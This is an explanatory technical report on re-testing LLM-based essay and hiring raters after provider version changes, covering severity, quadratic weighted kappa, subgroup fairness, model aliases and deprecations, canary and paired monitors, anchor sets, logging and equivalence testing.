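# Re-testing language model raters after a version change: performance and demographic fairness across GPT, Gemini and Claude releases

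## What a language model rater is, and why a new version is a different rater

A language model rater is a large language model that an organisation has set up to assign scores, for example to school essays, job applications, news summaries or another AI system's answers. The model is often GPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (Google) or Claude (Anthropic). All three companies release new versions every few months and eventually withdraw the old ones, so anyone who runs a rater for more than a year will probably have to replace its model. They will then need to re-test the rater, which means checking whether its scores still mean what they meant before.

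Exam researchers have studied this problem in human examiners for about a century. Two examiners can agree about which essays are better while one gives much higher marks overall. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies these researchers' methods to twelve language models, treating each as an examiner whose marking habits need measuring.

### From an essay to a score

A rater has five parts: the model, the prompt (the instructions sent with each piece of work), the rubric (the description of what earns each score), the settings, and the parser (the code that turns the model's reply into a number).

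Sunkavalli's main experiment illustrates all five. The essays were 977 practice pieces for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The rubric has five competencies, each scored from 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, so an essay can earn up to 1,000. The prompt contained the rubric and asked for the five scores in JSON, a format that programs can read. The settings were a temperature of 0.7, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and a reply limit of 100 tokens, or word fragments.

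Suppose a model gives an essay five scores: 120, 120, 80, 100 and 80. The fourth is invalid because the scale has no 100. Sunkavalli's parser moved such values to the nearest valid score, rounding down when they fell halfway between two, so the 100 becomes 80 and the essay gets a total of 480. A parser that rounded up would have turned the same reply into a total of 520.

Simpler parsers also carry risks. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) prompts the rater for a single number from 1 to 5, and its code takes the first valid whole number in the reply, retrying once if it finds none. This works as long as the model replies with only a number. If a new version began its replies with "On a scale of 1 to 5", the parser would record a 1 every time.

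The rubric and the prompt wording are also part of the instrument. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five on the same essays, the models' strictness changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model. Rewording the rubric barely changed the order of the models from lenient to strict in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. Temperature had less effect on strictness, with no model's average moving by more than 9 points in 1,000 between temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

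### What a test of a rater establishes

A test result holds for one version, on one task, with work from one population. People often quote such results more widely than that.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested a panel of models against four sets of human judgments and found that no model was best on all four. Moving from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.68 on one deliberately tricky set but barely changed it on another (0.78 against 0.77). Testing only on the first set would have led to the expectation of a large gain everywhere.

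The models Sunkavalli tested also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, an older public collection, and their strictness relative to the human markers shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations between the two collections. A model's strictness on one exam is therefore likewise a poor guide to its strictness on another. The comparison cannot isolate the cause, because language, essay type, rubric and human markers all differed. Neither collection records who the writers were, so the whole study, despite its 110,571 scoring calls, cannot show whether any of these raters treats demographic groups alike.

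### What changes between releases

The company that releases a new version may have changed several things that bear on scores, and outsiders can see only some of them.

**Training data.** A newer model has usually been trained on newer text, which could include the essays and mark schemes used to test it. Developers usually publish little about this text beyond a cutoff date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives January 2025 for that series. Sunkavalli looked for memorised essays by giving the models the first 150 words and checking whether they could continue the text. No model did so often enough to raise suspicion, though Sunkavalli calls this a weak way to detect memorisation.

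**Post-training.** After a model has learned from a large body of text, its maker trains it further, partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. This stage shapes how blunt or generous the model is, and plausibly how it responds to a name on a CV. Outsiders cannot inspect this stage, so they have to infer its effects from the model's behaviour. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) suggest that post-training explains why hiring bias changed direction between a 2023 model and later ones. Their data fit that explanation but do not test it, because the models also differed in many other ways.

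Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much. Changes to these settings are the easiest to see because companies have to document them for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, a request that does not mention reasoning ran without it on Sonnet 4.6 but runs with it on Sonnet 5.5. The guide also warns that the effort levels have been recalibrated since Sonnet 5, so "medium" is not the same amount of reasoning on both versions. GPT-6 Astra has no setting for zero reasoning, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises people who relied on that setting to use "low".

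**The serving system.** The provider of a hosted model chooses the numerical precision it runs at and how requests share a processor. Sunkavalli points out that such choices could change how strictly the model rates, and that nobody outside the provider can separate their effects from those of a change in the model itself. Users can separate them only if they hold the model's files and run it on their own fixed equipment.

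Some old settings stop working. Sonnet 5.5 rejects any request that sets a temperature, so the failure is visible. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, that model ignores a custom temperature. This is harder to notice, because a rater built to run at temperature 0 keeps returning scores under a setting its owner did not choose. Reasoning can also cause failures. A Sonnet 5.5 reply may begin with a reasoning block, and Anthropic warns that code that reads only the first block will fail. The limit on reply length now covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a cap of 100 tokens like Sunkavalli's could run out before any score appears. Sonnet 5.5 also declines requests in more categories than Sonnet 5 did, and a declined essay gets no score.

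This does not mean that the companies hide that a model has changed. Anthropic calls Sonnet 5 "a drop-in upgrade" for Sonnet 4.6 and lists two breaking changes alongside. But that phrase refers to software compatibility, and code that still runs can return different scores. Some measured differences have been large. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had.

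By contrast, Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model and found no reliable difference in accuracy between any neighbouring pair. In most of their tasks, however, the model chose the better of two answers. Such choices cannot show how strict a rater is, because a harsher rater may still pick the same answer. It is sensible to treat a new version as a different rater until someone has shown that the difference is small on the task in question.

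Yang and colleagues call the underlying difficulty *evaluator-replacement ambiguity*. When scores change after a model is replaced, the new model may be more accurate, biased in a new way, or weaker on one kind of item, or the parser may be processing its replies differently. A single accuracy figure is not enough to distinguish these explanations. For example, in one of their experiments, pairs of models debated before giving a final verdict. The code recorded "A" whenever it could not parse a first-round verdict, and did not count how often this happened. Final accuracy was up to 0.32 higher than first-round accuracy, but they decline to attribute the gain to the debate.

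### Severity and agreement

Two quantities do most of the work in comparing versions. *Severity* is how far a rater's scores lie, on average, from a reference, usually human scores of the same work. With $h_i$ for the human score of essay $i$, $m_i$ for the model's score and $n$ essays,

$$\text{severity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i).$$

A negative value means the rater is stricter than the humans. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports the same quantity as signed bias and cautions that $n$ counts only the items for which the parser recovered a score. A version that fails to return scores for the hardest essays can therefore look better than it is.

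*Agreement* is how closely the two sets of scores match. One measure is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(h,m)}{\sigma_h\,\sigma_m},$$

where the top line is the covariance of the two sets of scores and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, wherever that line happens to sit. Here are five invented essays on a scale of 1 to 6, with three invented raters.

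| Essay | Human | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Severity** | | 0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| **Correlation** | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| **QWK** | | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Raters A and B both correlate perfectly with the humans, but B scores every essay one grade lower. If the pass mark is 4, essay 3 passes under A and fails under B. The twelve models in Sunkavalli's study show the same pattern. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severities, which correlation does not measure, differed by up to 219 points on the 1,000-point scale.

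The usual measure in essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, which does react to severity. It compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(L-1)^2}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that the human graded $i$ and the model graded $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number we would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated, given how often each rater uses each grade. $L$ is the number of grades. Identical scores give 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

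The weights grow with the square of the gap, so a miss of two grades costs four times as much as a miss of one. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, show that the tables are unnecessary: the top of the fraction comes down to the sum of squared differences between the two raters, and the bottom to the sum that chance would give. For Rater B these are 5 and 25, hence 1 − 5/25 = 0.80. Their version rearranges into a form that shows where the penalties come from:

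$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\operatorname{cov}(h,m)}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_m^2 + \text{severity}^2}.$$

The denominator of QWK includes severity squared, so a strict or lenient rater has a lower QWK even when its ranking is perfect. Bunching scores together or spreading them too widely also lowers QWK. When agreement is positive, QWK cannot exceed the correlation, and a gap between the two is a sign that the level or spread of the scores is off.

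A rater can have a higher QWK than another and still give fewer essays the right grade. By the conventional labels in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a QWK of 0.60 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and 0.80 or more is "almost perfect". Rater B's agreement is "almost perfect", though it gives no essay the right grade. Rater C gets four essays in five exactly right and puts every essay on the correct side of the pass mark, but its QWK is lower because its grade for the best essay is off by two.

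According to the same paper, QWK depends on how the scores are distributed. If the human grades had been 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, a rater exactly one grade too strict would have a QWK of 0.53 instead of 0.80, even though it was just as strict. QWKs from different sets of essays are therefore not comparable, and a re-test has to run both versions on the same work and report severity alongside agreement.

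### Better on average, worse for one group

Every figure so far is an average over all the essays, and an average can improve while one group of people fares worse. The following numbers, again invented, are for an old and a new version of a rater on 200 essays. The average error is the typical distance from the human grade, in either direction.

| Writers | Essays | Average error, old | Average error, new | Severity, old | Severity, new |
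|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 160 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Smaller group | 40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Everyone | 200 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.20 | −0.12 |

Overall, the new version is more accurate and less severe, so a team that looked only at the overall results would switch. Writers in the smaller group would then lose a further 0.4 of a grade on average. The smaller the group, the less its losses affect the overall results. Relative to human scores of the same essays, the old version was equally strict with both groups, but the new one is stricter with the smaller group. If those human scores are fair, this is *differential rater functioning*, meaning that a rater treats one group more harshly than another when the quality of the work is the same.

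Something similar has happened in lending. Fuster and others (2022), cited by Gao and colleagues, found that machine learning models can predict credit outcomes more accurately while widening the gaps between racial groups, because some groups gain more than others from better prediction. Accuracy and fairness therefore need separate tests.

### High-stakes uses

How much testing a new version needs depends on the consequences of the score. A use is high-stakes when the score decides or heavily influences an outcome that matters to the person scored and that they cannot easily undo, such as passing an exam, being placed in a course, or being invited to interview. A tool that comments on practice drafts is usually not high-stakes, but it becomes so if a school starts copying its scores into students' records.

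Current law is clearest on hiring. Gao and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as "high risk" and that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Most of the largest US companies use Workday's screening software. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

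Which property of a rater is critical in a high-stakes decision depends on how the scores are used. In a pass/fail exam with a fixed cutscore, a change in severity alone can fail people who would have passed under the previous version. When an employer ranks applicants and interviews the top ten, a version that marks everyone down equally doesn't change who gets an interview, provided that it scores the whole pool, but one that marks down only some applicants can.

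## Finding out that the model behind a rater has changed

The organisation that runs a rater makes some changes to it, but the provider makes others, and the rater may keep returning scores without an error message. Whoever is responsible for the scores needs to know which changes call for a re-test and how to detect any that are unannounced.

### Events that call for a re-test

| Event | Who knows about it | What the user sees |
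|---|---|---|
| The organisation moves to a newer version | The organisation | A planned change |
| The provider retires the version in use | Anyone who reads the provider's notices | Requests fail, or a newer model answers them |
| The provider points a general name at a newer version | Usually anyone who reads the notices | Scores keep arriving |
| The provider alters the serving system under the same name | Sometimes only the provider | Scores keep arriving |
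| Someone edits the prompt, rubric, reasoning setting or parser | Whoever made the edit | Scores keep arriving |
| A vendor swaps the model inside a scoring product | The vendor | Scores keep arriving |

Editing a rater's prompt can change its scores more than replacing its model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, re-scored the same chatbot answers and text summaries after each kind of change. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the same model but telling it to mark more strictly moved them by up to 0.15 on the answers and 0.23 on the summaries. Li wrote that prompt to be strict, so an ordinary edit would probably change scores less.

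Prompts can also change by accident when people move them. OpenAI scheduled its feature for storing reusable prompts on its servers to shut down on 30 November 2026, and told users to move the text into their own code. A team that has moved its prompts should check that the wording is unchanged.

A change of model by the vendor is the hardest kind for a customer to detect, because a school or employer that buys a finished scoring product may never learn which model it uses. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of a change. Without that requirement, the customer's best option is to run the same test items through the product at regular intervals and compare the results.

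### What a model's name guarantees

A *snapshot* is a model name tied to one fixed release, while an *alias* is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer release. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use snapshots and aliases differently, and a name's form doesn't reliably show which kind it is.

Older Claude names carry a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. Names since the 4.6 generation are also snapshots, although they have no date and so look like aliases. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights (the numbers that training produced) or the configuration behind a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6, and any updated model gets a new name.

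OpenAI has long paired a short model name with a dated one, such as gpt-5 with gpt-5-2025-08-07. Its clearest example of an alias is chat-latest, which points to whichever model ChatGPT uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to chat-latest between 24 June and 24 November 2026, each with a recommendation to use a named model for production work instead.

Google sorts its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias such as gemini-flash-latest. Stable models "usually don't change", and Google recommends them for most production use. However, Google can redirect requests for a stable model to a different one. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it had deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stable model then eight weeks old, and that requests for it now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash.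 Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash were also redirected automatically, to 3.6 Flash.

Google has since redirected requests for two widely used older models to newer ones. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists the changes. Since 1 December, Gemini 3.8 Flash has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some old requests will fail because the newer models no longer accept certain settings. The rest will succeed, but the scores will come from a different rater. From 15 December, Gemini 4 Carbon will answer requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which was released on 13 October.

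| | Name that stays fixed | Name that can move | Stated minimum notice of retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-6 | claude-sonnet-4-5 and other short names for older models | 60 days | Fail |
| OpenAI | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | chat-latest | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Google | gemini-3.8-flash, while Google serves it | gemini-flash-latest | 2 weeks for previews; stable models vary | Often go to a newer model |

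Providers have sometimes given less notice than their stated minimum. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, with an exception for safety and compliance. It gave six months for GPT-5 but three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Google announced on 26 February 2026 that it would shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March, eleven days later, and then redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gave 29 days' notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September it had described the 2.5 models as "not deprecated" and available until further notice.

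Dates also depend on where the user buys access. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* covers only the platforms that Anthropic runs, and Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud set separate schedules for the same Claude models. Google's two services have also handled retired models differently. In May 2026, requests to a retired model on its Vertex AI cloud service typically returned an error, according to Google, whereas the Gemini API now often reroutes them. For a high-stakes rater, an error is inconvenient but much safer than rerouting.

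Sixty days' notice is not long if a re-test has to begin with finding human markers. It is better to have the human-scored essays ready before any notice arrives, and to run the old version on them while it is still available. For example, Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it on 30 November. It recommends replacing it with Sonnet 5.5, which skips two releases. A school that used Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic and saved no test scores can no longer measure how the two versions differ.

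### Changes under an unchanged name

A rater's scores can change even when the model snapshot is fixed. Anthropic says it can still update the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which turns the model's probabilities into words. These updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and Anthropic says they are the most likely explanation when a stable model starts to behave differently.

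OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a bug in how its system encoded images, which had made both models worse at understanding them, but kept the same model names. OpenAI documented the fix and advised anyone who used image inputs to rerun their evaluations. A rater that read photographs of handwritten exam scripts could therefore have marked the same script differently on the 24th and the 26th. The fix gave no reason to re-test raters that read only typed text.

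Text has been affected too. In a postmortem published in September 2025, Anthropic's engineers described three infrastructure bugs that had intermittently degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a different context length, affecting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A fault like this is hard to spot from outside because most requests still get a normal answer.

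Concern about changing models goes back to the first year of ChatGPT. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the model's behaviour had changed but it had not lost capability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" whatever the number, and the June version tended to answer "not prime", so the test mostly measured a change in the default answer. When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, accuracy fell less, from 84% to 51%.

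The objection is good if the question is whether GPT-4 had become less able. It matters much less for a rater, because a rater's scores are its behaviour, and a stricter default can fail students even if it ranks them as well as before.

Early evidence on essay scoring points in the same direction but is limited. Pack and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Claude 2 score essays by English learners on two dates. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, reports that the models' correlations with human scores were lower on the second date, and that this suggests model updates can undermine consistency. The drop alone does not show that updates were the cause, since correlations also vary from run to run. Gayed's own rater is not subject to provider updates because it is a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 model, run from downloaded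 files that no provider can alter.

### Canaries

A *canary* is a small fixed set of items that the rater scores repeatedly, so that a change in the results reveals a change in the rater. It needs no human scores, because the comparison is with the rater's own earlier results. It works like this:

1. Choose a dozen or so items that range from weak to strong, and use them for nothing else.
2. Fix the prompt, rubric, settings and parser, and keep a copy of each.
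3. Score every item several times on the first day. This shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.
4. Score the items again on a schedule, and also just before and after any important batch of real work.
5. Compare each item's result with its own baseline, counting errors and refusals as results. If the difference exceeds the normal variation, stop relying on new scores until someone has found the reason.

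Sunkavalli had every model score 12 canary essays, separate from those in the main analysis, at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at the boundary between days, and at the end. Any shift in a model's scores on these essays would have halted collection and voided the affected data.

The canary requests detected one problem. Between the Portuguese and the English essays, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off accounts like Sunkavalli's, so all 12 canary requests failed at the next sweep. The rule about voiding data did not apply, because Sunkavalli had lost access to the model and its scoring had not silently changed. Sunkavalli kept Sonnet 4's Portuguese scores and continued with the other eleven models. Any failed request would have revealed the loss of access, so the episode is no evidence that 12 essays can catch a subtle change.

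Sonnet 4 had completed only one clean sweep, 2.8 minutes before its last Portuguese essay. That sweep could be used to verify the model at the end of the Portuguese scoring, but not at the start.

Sunkavalli's method also needs adjusting for newer models. Small changes are easier to see at temperature 0, where replies vary less. But GPT-6 Astra does not support a custom temperature, and Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject it. Under Anthropic's API version dated 21 October 2026, every Claude model rejects it. With these models, the only way to reduce the noise is to score each canary several times and average the scores. Averaging is sensible even at temperature 0, since only one of the eleven models Sunkavalli tested at that setting gave identical scores every time.

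Twelve items are also too few to catch some faults reliably. If the routing bug in Sonnet 4 had affected requests at random, a sweep of 12 would have had about a 9% chance of including at least one misrouted request at the initial rate of 0.8%, and an 88% chance at the peak rate of 16%. Frequent small sweeps are better at catching this kind of fault than one large sweep a month.

### The paired monitor

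A canary is good at raising suspicion. To measure how much stricter or more lenient a rater has become, Sunkavalli tested a *paired monitor*. Both versions score the same $m$ essays, and for each essay one subtracts the old score from the new. If $\bar d$ is the average difference and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{m}}.$$

A value far from zero means chance is an unlikely explanation for the shift. The test is sensitive because both versions score the same essays. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese collection, the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, while the differences between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of only 47 to 104 points.

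Sunkavalli simulated this monitor on five version changes, whose true shifts ranged from 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Each score was an average of three runs. With 20 essays, the monitor detected each of four changes at least 86% of the time. When the version had not changed, it raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time. The fifth change, a shift of 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, needed about 100 essays, with which the monitor detected it 99% of the time.

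The number of essays should therefore follow from the smallest shift that would matter. For a power of 0.8 at the usual 5% level, a standard approximation is

$$m \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s_d}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is that smallest shift. If the differences have a standard deviation of 60 points and a 30-point shift would matter, about 32 essays are enough. If a 15-point shift would matter, the monitor needs about 126, because halving the shift quadruples the number.

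Monitoring agreement with human scores is a less efficient way to detect a change. For the largest shift, between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, a monitor based on QWK had a power of 0.77 with 20 essays and 0.93 with 50. It also cannot show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient.

The paired monitor needs only the old version's saved scores, not access to the old version itself, provided that the prompt and parser have not changed since. It cannot detect changes that leave the average score the same, such as when a new version marks weak essays up and strong ones down by the same amount, or scores a few writers lower and the rest slightly higher. The monitor can show that a re-test is urgent, but if the version is known to have changed, a re-test is needed even when the monitor detects nothing.

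### Has the rater changed, or the work?

The first sign of trouble is often a fall in average scores. The rater may have become stricter, or this term's essays may be weaker, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. A school that guesses wrong might blame its teaching for a change in the software, or dismiss a real decline as a fault in the rater.

Li distinguishes a change in the rater from a change in the essays by using an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of human-scored work that every version of the rater scores. The rater receives one anchor at regular intervals among the ordinary items. New essays may get better or worse, but the anchors and their human scores stay the same, so if the gap between the rater's scores and the human scores changes, the rater must have changed.

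Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every week for a year, would have about a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm if the weekly results were independent. Li tried what he calls the industry default, which is to rerun a test on the most recent scores after each new score. In simulated streams where nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of those made up of chatbot answers and 67% of those made up of summaries.

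His alternative resembles a gambler betting that the rater has changed. With the rater's score $y$ and the human score $h$ both between 0 and 1, the gap for each re-scored anchor is

$$g = \frac{y-h+1}{2}.$$

Let $q$ be the average gap for the original rater. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each re-scored anchor multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(q-g),$$

where the stake $\lambda$ depends only on earlier results. A second gambler bets in the opposite direction, on greater leniency. While the rater is unchanged, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the wealth has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. This holds however often anyone looks. Li's chatbot answers had scores for five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. With two directions for each there were ten gamblers, which kept the total false alarm rate to at most 10%.

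If the rater becomes stricter by 0.15, the gap $g$ falls by 0.075. With a stake of 1, the wealth then grows by 7.5% per anchor and, ignoring noise, passes 100 after 64 anchors.

A second monitor of the same kind checks the ordinary items for a fall in quality. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the conclusion is that the work has changed. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set waiting period after the second monitor does, the conclusion is that the rater has changed, because a changed rater makes the second monitor's alarm unreliable.

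Li tested two real changes of rater, a new model and a stricter prompt, each introduced 300 items into a stream of 1,200. After every fifth item, the rater re-scored one of 200 anchors. The method detected the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and 50 of 60 with summaries. It never wrongly attributed this switch to a change in the work, but as Li points out, the second monitor detects only falls, so a more lenient rater could hardly have set it off. The stricter prompt was a fairer test. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method wrongly attributed that change to the work in 10 of 120 runs with chatbot answers and none of 120 with summaries.

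These results depend on having enough anchors. In a simulation of a large shift towards strictness, with only 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, the method misattributed 48 of 60 changes in the rater to the work being scored. The second monitor had reacted to the falling scores long before the anchor scores showed a change. Even the full set-up took a median of 498 items, or about 100 re-scored anchors, to detect the lenient switch in the chatbot answers. That is too slow for an exam where 400 essays are marked in one afternoon, so there it is better to run the paired monitor before marking starts. Li's method suits a rater that works continuously and whose model might change on any day.

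If the rater and the work change at the same time, the anchor check shows only that the rater has changed. Someone has to recalibrate the rater before they can tell whether the work has changed too. The old human scores on the anchors can also stop being the right comparison if teachers come to expect something different from a good essay.

### What to log

None of these methods can reconstruct a past change unless someone kept the records. Sunkavalli stored every request and reply word for word, together with the request ID, response time and service headers. For a rater in regular use, the log should hold for each score:

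- the date and time, the platform, the API version and the request ID
- the model name in the request, and the model name in the reply where the provider returns one
- the exact prompt and rubric, or a version number that leads to them
- every setting, including the reasoning level and those left at their defaults
- the full reply, the parser's version and the score it extracted
- errors, refusals and retries

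Logging the full reply lets someone run a corrected parser over old results. The log should also include default settings because a provider can change them, as Anthropic did with reasoning in Sonnet 5.5. A mismatch between the requested and returned model names can reveal rerouting at once, but matching names do not rule out a change in the serving system.

The canary and anchor results belong in the same log as the provider's notices and the date someone read them. A short script can automate part of this by checking every morning for the shutdown dates OpenAI publishes in its machine-readable list of models.

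## Setting the pass criteria: measurement standards and legal duties

A re-test can settle whether to adopt a new version only if someone has already decided what counts as a pass. Testing organisations have published numerical limits for essay-scoring software, and several laws impose duties on people who use raters in education and hiring. Few of these rules directly address replacing a model, so the organisation running the rater must set some limits itself.

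### Why the criteria come first

A team that has already seen the new version's scores can usually find a standard that those scores meet. Sunkavalli set a limit of 0.02 on the change in QWK, and the data for the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 were compatible with a loss of 0.021. Anyone who wanted that upgrade and saw the result before setting the limit would be tempted to set it at 0.025 instead.

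McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2022), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, give the same reason for agreeing on thresholds before an evaluation. They wrote the guide for ETS, which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, and they want everyone with an interest in the scores, including the client, to agree on the thresholds.

A complete pass criterion includes both a threshold and the number of datasets on which the model must meet it. Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli predicted that the best model would come closer to a trained marker's scores than a second trained marker does, but did not specify on how many of the four sets of English essays this had to hold. It held on one. Sunkavalli disclosed both possible readings and counted the prediction as a failure, but a team with a deadline might have counted it as a success.

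The written criteria should therefore name the essays, the measure and its formula, the limit, the confidence level and the groups to compare. They also need a rule for combining results. With ten groups, chance alone may push one past a limit, so the team should decide beforehand whether a single failure fails the version. McCaffrey and colleagues treat thresholds as checkpoints for a wider judgment, not as automatic pass/fail rules. The team can still set thresholds early if the plan also names who will make that judgment.

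### Equivalence testing

Finding no statistically significant difference between two versions does not show that they are the same, because a test with few essays can miss even a large difference. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, a team could make a new version more likely to pass by testing fewer essays.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. It starts from the assumption that the versions differ by at least some margin, and they pass only if the data rule that out. With $\Delta$ for the new version's QWK minus the old version's, and a margin of 0.02, the data have to reject two claims:

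$$\Delta \le -0.02 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta \ge +0.02.$$

Testing each claim at the 5% level amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies entirely between −0.02 and +0.02.

Sunkavalli ran this test on five version changes. For the change from Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick, two open-weight models from Meta, the 90% interval was −0.013 to +0.030. Its midpoint is 0.0085 and its half-width is 0.0215. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, dividing the half-width by 1.645 gives a standard error of about 0.0131. The two test statistics are then

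$$\frac{0.0085+0.02}{0.0131}\approx 2.18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.02-0.0085}{0.0131}\approx 0.88.$$

The first is above 1.645, so the data rule out a loss of 0.02 or more. The second is below it, so a gain of 0.02 or more remains possible. The two models therefore did not pass as equivalent, even though the interval includes zero and an ordinary test would have found no difference. None of the other four changes passed either, including the three between Claude versions.

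With 977 essays, the Llama comparison could hardly have passed. Even if the observed difference had been exactly zero, the interval would have run from −0.0215 to +0.0215, slightly wider than the margin on both sides. For an 80% chance of passing when the two versions truly agree equally well with humans, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.0068, which would take about 3,600 essays. A margin of 0.05 would need about 570. Few schools have thousands of human-scored essays, so a team should check whether it can test a margin before setting it. The margin itself should depend on how much loss of agreement would matter. A team that cannot get enough essays for that margin should record that it could not establish equivalence, rather than widen the margin to fit the essays it has.

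A one-sided test is often more sensible for agreement with humans. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed the equivalence test because its QWK was at least 0.12 *higher* than its predecessor's, which is no reason to reject it. A *non-inferiority* test checks only whether the new version is worse by more than the margin. The change from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick would pass this test on QWK, since its interval stays above −0.02. Severity needs the two-sided test because a shift in either direction changes who passes an exam. Llama 4 Maverick marked the same essays 71 points lower out of 1,000 than Llama 3.3 did, which would clearly fail any reasonable limit on severity.

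### The established limits for essay scoring

Most numerical criteria for automated essay scoring go back to *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). ETS researchers still cite its thresholds, and the first three below are as given in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023).

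| Comparison | Limit |
|---|---|
| Automated scores with human scores | QWK or correlation of at least 0.70 |
| Loss of agreement relative to two humans | Less than 0.10 |
| Standardised mean difference, all writers | Less than 0.15 in either direction |
| Standardised mean difference, each subgroup | Usually 0.10; some programmes use 0.15 |

The *standardised mean difference* is severity divided by the standard deviation of the human scores:

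$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar m-\bar h}{\sigma_h}.$$

Some programmes divide by a standard deviation pooled from both sets of scores. The framework is usually cited for the stricter limit of 0.10 for subgroups, but McCaffrey and colleagues describe common practice as "0.10 or 0.15". They divide by the standard deviation of the whole sample, not the subgroup's.

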